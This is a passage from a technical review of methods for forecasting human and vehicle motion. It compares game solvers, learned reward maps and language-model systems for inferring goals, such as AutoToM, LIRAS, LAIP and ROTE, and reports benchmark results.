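One method reduces the risk of a wrong optimum by dividing the possible trajectories into regions with one optimum each. When two cars merge, for example, the regions differ in which car goes first and when. A separate network predicts the likely regions. During training, the recording shows which region is correct, so the solver searches there. The method requires a scene whose possible trajectories the builder can divide this way.

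In *Energy-based Potential Games for Joint Motion Forecasting and Control*, Diehl, Klosek and colleagues (2023) instead train a network to predict several starting trajectories and run the solver from each. They also treat each solver step as a layer of the network and pass gradients back through every step. This "unrolled" gradient is correct for whatever trajectory the solver returns, even if the solver stopped early, but the trajectory may still be poor.

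A solver's starting point can matter a great deal. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026), which is about planning a driverless car's own path, reports that accuracy and safety fell substantially when the solver started from zero instead of from the network's suggestion. Replacing the learned cost weights with constants did only moderate harm. A good start helps the solver avoid bad optima, but the network may then have largely chosen the maneuver before planning begins.

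### Accuracy with a game solver

Diehl and colleagues tested three networks on recordings from highway ramps, each with and without a game solver as the last stage. The versions without the solver also predicted everyone's movements jointly. The table gives errors in meters for the best of five forecasts. For the joint error, a single forecast must be right about everyone in the scene at once.

| Network | One road user, no solver | One road user, with solver | Joint, no solver | Joint, with solver |
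|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-LSTM | 0.82 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 0.99 |
| VIBES | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| HiVT-M | 0.78 | 0.83 | 1.04 | 1.03 |

The solver made the forecasts for different road users slightly more compatible, but two of the three networks became worse at predicting individuals. For VIBES, removing the explicit goals raised the joint error from 0.99 to 1.10 meters, while replacing the learned starting points with zeros raised it only to 1.01. Diehl and colleagues trained and tested on the same collection of recordings, so the comparison doesn't measure transfer to other collections.

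Geiger and Straehle used far less data, with 25 merges from one highway dataset and 23 from another after filtering. Averaged over seven seconds, their basic model's error was 3.6 meters on the first dataset, compared with 5.0 and 5.2 for two networks. On the second, all three were within 0.1 meters of one another. Adding the assumption that drivers want to stay close to their recent speed reduced the model's errors to 2.9 and 3.2 meters, respectively. With so few merges, this is only weak evidence that a game solver helps when recordings are scarce, as they usually are at a workbench.

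In another test, a car on the highway had to make an emergency stop, which no recorded driver did. The solver found two sensible outcomes. Either the car stops completely and the other car merges in front, or it keeps rolling slowly and the other car follows. This shows that a solver can apply learned preferences to a new task, but the outcomes could not be compared with what a human driver did.

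Newer work addresses a related weakness, overconfidence about what the other person wants. When a car has only just entered an intersection, its movement may fit both going straight and turning left, but a method that finds only the best-fitting goal may return only "straight". *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (Jain, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a latent-variable network to produce a distribution over goals, and passes samples from it through a game solver during training. Because of the solver, the samples come to represent something concrete, such as the other driver's destination, without anyone labeling the recordings. The network can also use camera images, so a turn signal can help it infer the goal before the car has moved. In simulation, this approach led to safer decisions than methods that use a single estimate.

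### When a flexible reward becomes imitation

A planner inside a network doesn't guarantee that the forecast generalizes like a plan. Take any policy π that a network could learn by behavior cloning, and define the reward for each action as

r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

Now run a maximum entropy planner, with V(s) for the value of a state and V = 0 at the end of the forecast. One step earlier,

V(s) = log Σₐ exp(r(s, a) + 0) = log Σₐ π(a | s) = log 1 = 0

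The same is true at every earlier step, so the planner chooses each action with probability exp(r(s, a)) = π(a | s). It reproduces the cloned policy exactly, including its mistakes in new layouts. Planning adds nothing here because the reward can express any behavior. A reward helps with generalization only if something limits it, such as a rule that the same object gets the same reward everywhere.

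Reward maps are a little more limited because they score squares instead of actions. But the network produces a new map for each scene, and in GoIRL the features of every square can include information about the car's past and the rest of the road. A flexible enough network could therefore put high rewards along the path it predicts and let the planner trace it. The map would then encode a forecast, even though it looks like a set of preferences.

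Many reward functions fit the same recorded behavior, so the recordings can't show whether a learned reward is the right one. *GIFT* (2026) warns that a learned reward may give arbitrary or misleading values to states outside its training data, and tries to tie the reward to the person's underlying intent. A better planner would not help, since it would only find the best path according to the wrong rewards.

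Fixed features, such as distance to a goal and control effort, restrict a cost function more, but their weights can still be flexible if a network predicts new ones for each scene. In an example from Diehl and colleagues, the same car has a higher weight on keeping its desired speed in one predicted future than in the other. A driver probably doesn't have two sets of preferences at once, so these weights partly describe the outcome rather than what the driver wants. *A Forward-Inverse Dynamic Game Framework for Enhanced Multi-Agent Trajectory Planning* (2026) also uses a network to predict each agent's weights from recent trajectories and, optionally, the map. If an engineer corrects a weight in one scene, the network will still predict the old value in similar scenes.

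*Inverse Mixed Strategy Games with Generative Trajectory Models* (Sun, Trautman and Murphey, 2025) makes the cost itself a neural network. A learned forecaster first samples trajectories for each agent as if no one else were there. The game then multiplies each sample's weight by exp(−h), where h is its expected cost given what the others may do. Suppose the forecaster gives the cup reach 0.9 and the tool reach 0.1, and the arm's position adds a cost of 3 to the cup reach only. After the weights are renormalized, the cup's probability falls to 0.31. If the forecaster never samples a reach around the box, the game can't add one, even if its cost would be low. The method needs fewer than 100 demonstrations and less than 20 minutes of training, but the tests used simulated agents.

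### When later stages override the plan

Even a good plan may have little influence if a network can change it afterward. Suppose GoIRL's planner gives the cup a probability of 0.9 and the tool 0.1, but the refinement network gives the cup 0.05 and the tool 0.95. Multiplying each object's two probabilities and rescaling the results leaves the cup with only 0.32. The refinement network can also move the path.

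On Argoverse, it seems to make only small corrections, since removing it raised the final error from 1.173 to 1.181 meters. But the network that turns plans into curves also receives the car's past movement, so it could learn to rely on that movement instead of the plan. We don't know how either network behaves when a new layout makes the plan unusual.

*Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) measured a conflict of this kind. A user sets a cost, for example to make simulated people avoid an area, and a planner chooses movements using both this cost and a learned score. Compared with using the user's cost alone, adding the learned score slightly lowered compliance with the user's instruction, from 0.858 to 0.824, but improved all eight measures of motion quality.

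Giving the explicit part more control does not always help. *PLAN-S* (2026) compared hand-written and learned cost maps for planning a driverless car's own path. The learned map scored 17.2 points higher on hard scenes, while the hand-written one did better on medium and easy scenes. Like the rule-based planners discussed earlier, hand-written cost maps can fail in the situations where an engineer would most want to rely on them.

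The strongest claim for hybrids comes from a doctoral thesis on driving, *A journey toward generalizable trajectory forecasting models* (Bahari, 2024), which reports that combining knowledge-based and data-driven forecasters gave better accuracy and generalization than either alone. This doesn't establish that reward maps and game solvers improve both. Their good accuracy on familiar data is well supported, but the evidence on new layouts is mostly pictures and small examples.

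A better test would be to record people in many changed layouts and compare a hybrid with an equally well-designed network without a planner. To test directly whether the plan drives the forecast, the engineer could also set the reward for stopping at the cup to a very low value and leave every other input alone. If the final forecast still ends at the cup, the later networks are bypassing the planner, and correcting the reward map will not correct the robot's predictions.

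A builder can reduce this risk by computing each square's reward only from what is on or near it, and by limiting refinement to a few centimeters. Both restrictions would probably make forecasts at the old bench somewhat less accurate, since the network could no longer use every pattern in the recordings. They would also make errors in the reward easier to see, because no later stage could mask them.

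## Using language models to write the rational-agent model

A rational-agent model contains only the goals, beliefs and costs that its builder put into it. A language model could supply some that the builder forgot, because its training text describes many everyday situations. Given a description of the bench, it might suggest that someone holding a pen wants a notepad, even if nobody has recorded a person reaching for one. The robot can then use Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each suggestion is, given the person's movements.

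### From a question to a model of the person

AutoToM, the system built by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, answers questions about what someone in a story or video believes or wants. ("ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to infer mental states.) It takes these steps:

1. A language model extracts the situation, actions and statements from the text and arranges them on a timeline.
2. It proposes the fewest mental variables that could answer the question, such as a belief or a goal. At first, the program considers only the last moment on the timeline.
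3. It suggests a few possible values for each variable. The program drops the ones that hardly fit the scene.
4. It estimates the probabilities that connect the variables, for example how likely someone with a certain belief and goal is to take the observed action.
5. The program combines these estimates into a probability for each answer.
6. If the result is too uncertain, the program adds a variable. If that doesn't help enough, it adds an earlier moment and tries again.

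To decide whether to continue, the program computes

U = −H − 0.02 × (number of mental variables)

where H = −Σ p ln p is the entropy of the answers, a measure of uncertainty. It stops when U reaches −0.693.

In one story, a florist sees fresh roses, a monkey damages them unnoticed, and the florist starts arranging them. The question is whether she believes they are fresh. The first model contains only her observations and beliefs, and it gives each answer a probability of 0.5. U is then −0.733, which is too low, so the program adds her goal of making a beautiful bouquet and takes her action into account. Because she probably wouldn't arrange roses she knew were damaged, the probability that she believes they are fresh rises to 0.97, and U rises to −0.195.

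This rule favors models that give a confident answer, even if they fit the person's behavior poorly. Suppose AutoToM's list of goals for the bench contains only the cup and the tool, but the person wants a notepad that is ahead and slightly to the left. In the earlier bench model, one step left gives the cup a probability of 0.88, and further steps forward don't change that. U is about −0.39, so the program would accept the cup, although neither goal explains why the hand keeps moving forward.

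AutoToM averaged 80.9 percent accuracy on five sets of test questions. GPT-4o, the language model it uses, averaged 63.4 percent on its own. When the researchers chose the variables by hand for each set, the average was 82.7 percent, so automating this choice lowered accuracy by 1.8 points. A fixed model that always included beliefs, observations and goals reached 72.0 percent.

### Writing code for a planner

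AutoToM has no planner. Its language model directly estimates how likely an action is, and these estimates can be wrong when a task takes several steps. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) introduces LIRAS, which uses a planner for this part. In LIRAS, a language model turns a description of the situation into code for the objects, the possible actions and their effects. It also specifies the agent's possible goals and beliefs, the costs of actions and what the agent can see. A vision model identifies what is in each square of a grid. A planner then computes the cost of each action, and the Boltzmann rule converts these costs into probabilities.

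The table gives correlations between the system's ratings and people's ratings of the same animations. In the food truck task, a student walks around a campus and can't see every truck. In the terrain task, an astronaut crosses different kinds of ground to collect packages. In the mazes, a player needs keys to reach one of several gems. For the middle column, the same language model wrote the code but answered the questions itself, without the planner.

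| Task | LIRAS | Code but no planner | OpenAI o3 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food trucks, beliefs | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| Food trucks, desires | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Terrain, value of packages | 0.87 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Terrain, cost of walking | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.80 |
| Maze, each key opens one door | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Maze, keys are reusable | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Maze, keys open doors of another color | 0.74 | −0.11 | 0.79 |

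The planner clearly matters when the language model is small, as Gemini 2.0 Flash was here. The case for adding one to a large model is weaker, because o3 did slightly better than LIRAS on two of these tasks without any explicit agent model, and much stronger language models have appeared since.

The mazes also show how one sentence can change a prediction. In one animation, the player walks toward a key at the top right. If each key works once, people and LIRAS both favor gem B, because the player could get the other gems using closer keys. If keys are reusable, this key could open both doors on the way to gem A, so people and LIRAS rate A and B about equally likely. On their own, the language models still favor B. Similarly, an engineer at the bench could write that the tool now needs a battery from the drawer, and the planner would predict that the person will reach for the drawer first.

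LIRAS needs a world divided into squares and an explicit description of its rules. It requests new code until a version runs, but code that runs can still describe the bench wrongly. Ying and colleagues also tried AutoToM on their animations, but its answers were unreliable because the vision models they used to describe the scenes in words made many errors.

### Who calculates the probabilities

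Having the language model do less of the work helps even without a planner. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025) tested this in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* with a system called LAIP. Its language model can propose hypotheses about a person's preferences, and estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Ordinary code then applies Bayes' rule.

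In the main test of LAIP, a person walks toward a Japanese restaurant, finds it closed, and turns back to eat at a Chinese one. A Mexican restaurant is also open. The person probably prefers Japanese food, then Chinese, then Mexican. LAIP gave this ranking, one of 20 hypotheses, a probability of 48 percent, while GPT-4o alone gave it 1 percent. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person turned back anyway, LAIP lowered the probability to 0.3 percent.

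The researchers repeated the task with seven language models and ten different walks. The results correlated with those of an exact Bayesian model for all seven language models when ordinary code applied Bayes' rule, but for only three when the language model did this calculation from the same estimates. Having code do the arithmetic therefore helps smaller models in particular.

The estimates themselves can also be poor. A large language model knows a lot about households but may not know how people act in a particular one, and retraining it is difficult. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, whose belief-tracking formula appeared earlier, therefore train a small model on the new setting and use the change in its output to correct the large one:

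π(a) ∝ π_large(a) × π_small, trained(a) / π_small, untrained(a)

Suppose someone at the bench is thirsty, and the large model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a reach for the cup and 0.4 to a reach for the tool. If training moved the small model from 0.5 for each to 0.8 for the cup and 0.2 for the tool, the corrected probability of the cup is 0.86. The scalable Bayesian planner compares only the hypotheses supplied in the question, so it can't consider goals missing from them.

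Three of the systems have results on MMToM-QA, a set of questions about people looking for objects in a simulated apartment. Each question has two answer choices, so guessing would score 50 percent.

| Who answers | Input | Beliefs | Goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Text | 62.0% | 34.0% |
| LAIP with GPT-4 | Text | not reported | 67.5% |
| People | Text | 91.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | Text and video | 55.7% | 32.3% |
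| AutoToM with GPT-4o | Text and video | 88.7% | 62.3% |
| Scalable Bayesian planner | Text and video | 87.1% | 76.9% |
| People | Text and video | 97.5% | 88.5% |

On questions about goals, the language models alone did worse than guessing, so they must have been making the same mistakes repeatedly. For one type of goal question, in which the person has just learned something new, GPT-4 was right 2.7 percent of the time and LAIP 80.4 percent. Models designed for longer reasoning did better alone, but on the text version o3-mini averaged 55.6 percent over both kinds of question and DeepSeek-R1 61.5 percent, compared with 77.8 percent for the scalable planner.

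With video, the scalable planner scored 81.3 percent overall, compared with 76.7 percent for the best earlier method. The planner's small model trained on 1,000 videos from the same apartment simulator, which probably explains much of its lead over AutoToM on goals.

### Routines in place of goals

All these systems assume people act on goals or preferences, but much of what people do at work is routine. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) present ROTE, which has a language model write 30 short programs that would reproduce a person's actions and replaces those that predict badly. Each program predicts one next action, which gets probability 1 − ε, and the other actions share the remaining ε. ROTE then weights the programs by Bayes' rule, using the language model's probability for each program's text as its prior.

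Suppose a worker can take a part from the left tray, take one from the right tray, or wait. The worker goes left, right, left. Two candidate programs start out equally likely: one alternates between the trays, and the other always goes left. With ε = 0.1, the action a program chooses has probability 0.9 and each of the other two has probability 0.05. The observed actions therefore have probability 0.9³ = 0.729 under the alternating program and 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.041 under the other. The alternating program now has a weight of 0.95, and the forecast probability that the worker goes right next is 0.86. A planner that knows only the current positions of the hand and the trays could not learn this pattern.

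The tests used a simulated household and a small grid world with blocks to carry. In the grid world, some of the behavior came from ten scripted agents and some from ten people acting out the same routines. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly with its best language model, measured over several steps ahead in the grid world and for the next action only in the household.

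| Behavior | ROTE | Language model alone | AutoToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agents in the grid | 52% | 34% | 20% |
| People in the grid | 33% | 18% | 16% |
| Language-model agents doing chores | 54% | 33% | 5% |

With six possible actions in the grid, random guessing would be right 17 percent of the time, so only ROTE predicted people's actions clearly better than chance. ROTE also significantly outperformed behavior cloning in both settings. In the grid, it needed only 20 observed steps of one agent to do this, while the behavior cloning network had trained on hundreds of recordings.

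The comparison with inverse planning is much less convincing. AutoToM ran on small language models here, and with two of the three it scored zero on every task, probably more because the program failed to run properly than because it predicted people badly. The routines also favored ROTE, since most were patterns such as patrolling the walls. People who predicted the same behavior were about as accurate as ROTE at the next step, but they did better on routines with a goal, such as carrying the pink blocks to a corner.

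ROTE's programs also transferred to new layouts. After observing an agent in one layout, ROTE predicted the agent's next ten actions in another more accurately than the other methods did, although less accurately than in the original layout. A program for "follow the wall counterclockwise" applies to any room with walls.

An engineer can read and edit such a program, but it may explain very little. Jha and colleagues give an example in which the agent picks up any block it stands on and otherwise makes a random unblocked move.

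### Fitting this into a robot's schedule

AutoToM needs about 30 calls to a language model per question. If each call took half a second and they ran one after another, an answer would take 15 seconds, while a reach across the bench takes about a second.

Code that the robot can reuse is therefore a better fit. ROTE is slower than behavior cloning for the first prediction, but afterward it only runs its programs, and its computing time grows far more slowly with the number of steps predicted than that of the other language-model methods. LIRAS could divide the work similarly, with the language model writing the goals and rules when the task changes and the planner updating the probabilities during each reach. Nobody has yet shown this with a moving hand, and LIRAS would first need a planner for continuous movement.

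The closest robot study works at a slower pace. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, have a person and a robot take turns at cooking steps, such as boiling water. A language model keeps a list of possible dishes and revises it after every action or remark. If someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and boils water, the robot fetches pasta. It asks a question when

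H > C ln n

where H is the entropy over the n dishes on the list and C is the cost of interrupting, which is high just after a question and then falls. At the bench, a probability of 0.88 for the cup and 0.12 for the tool gives H = 0.37. Since ln 2 is 0.69, the robot would ask only if C were below 0.53. In simulated cooking and a small demonstration with a real robot, this method made fewer mistakes than versions that used only speech or only actions.

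Such methods are not yet standard in robotics. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) uses policies that researchers specify by hand for each goal and lists generating these policies with language or vision-language models as future work.

### Distribution shift in the proposals

The planner in LIRAS can handle a new layout, but its goals and rules come from a language model, which also learned from data. The model's suggestions will probably be good for common situations and worse for unusual ones. If a worker uses the tool as a paperweight, a language model may list only reasons to pick it up and use it. Gelpí and colleagues also warn that the proposals can be biased or stereotyped.

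Existing tests provide little evidence of how serious this is. The scalable planner scored between 79.7 and 80.5 percent in five new settings, including a medieval castle and outer space, compared with 81.3 percent in the original apartment. These scores are encouraging, but castles and spaceships are common in stories, and the questions still supplied the possible answers. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the training data of language models contain many grid worlds and programs for agents in them, so good results in a grid world may not carry over to a particular factory's bench.

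A robot can at least check whether the listed goals explain the movements it observes. The builder could add a goal called "something else", under which all movements are equally likely, and give it a starting probability of 0.1. In the earlier bench model, five steps of steady reaching for the cup lower that probability to less than 0.01, while five steps straight ahead, toward the unlisted notepad, raise it to 0.34. If the probability rises, the robot could keep its arm clear, send the language model a new picture of the bench and ask for more goals. If none of those fit either, it could ask the person.
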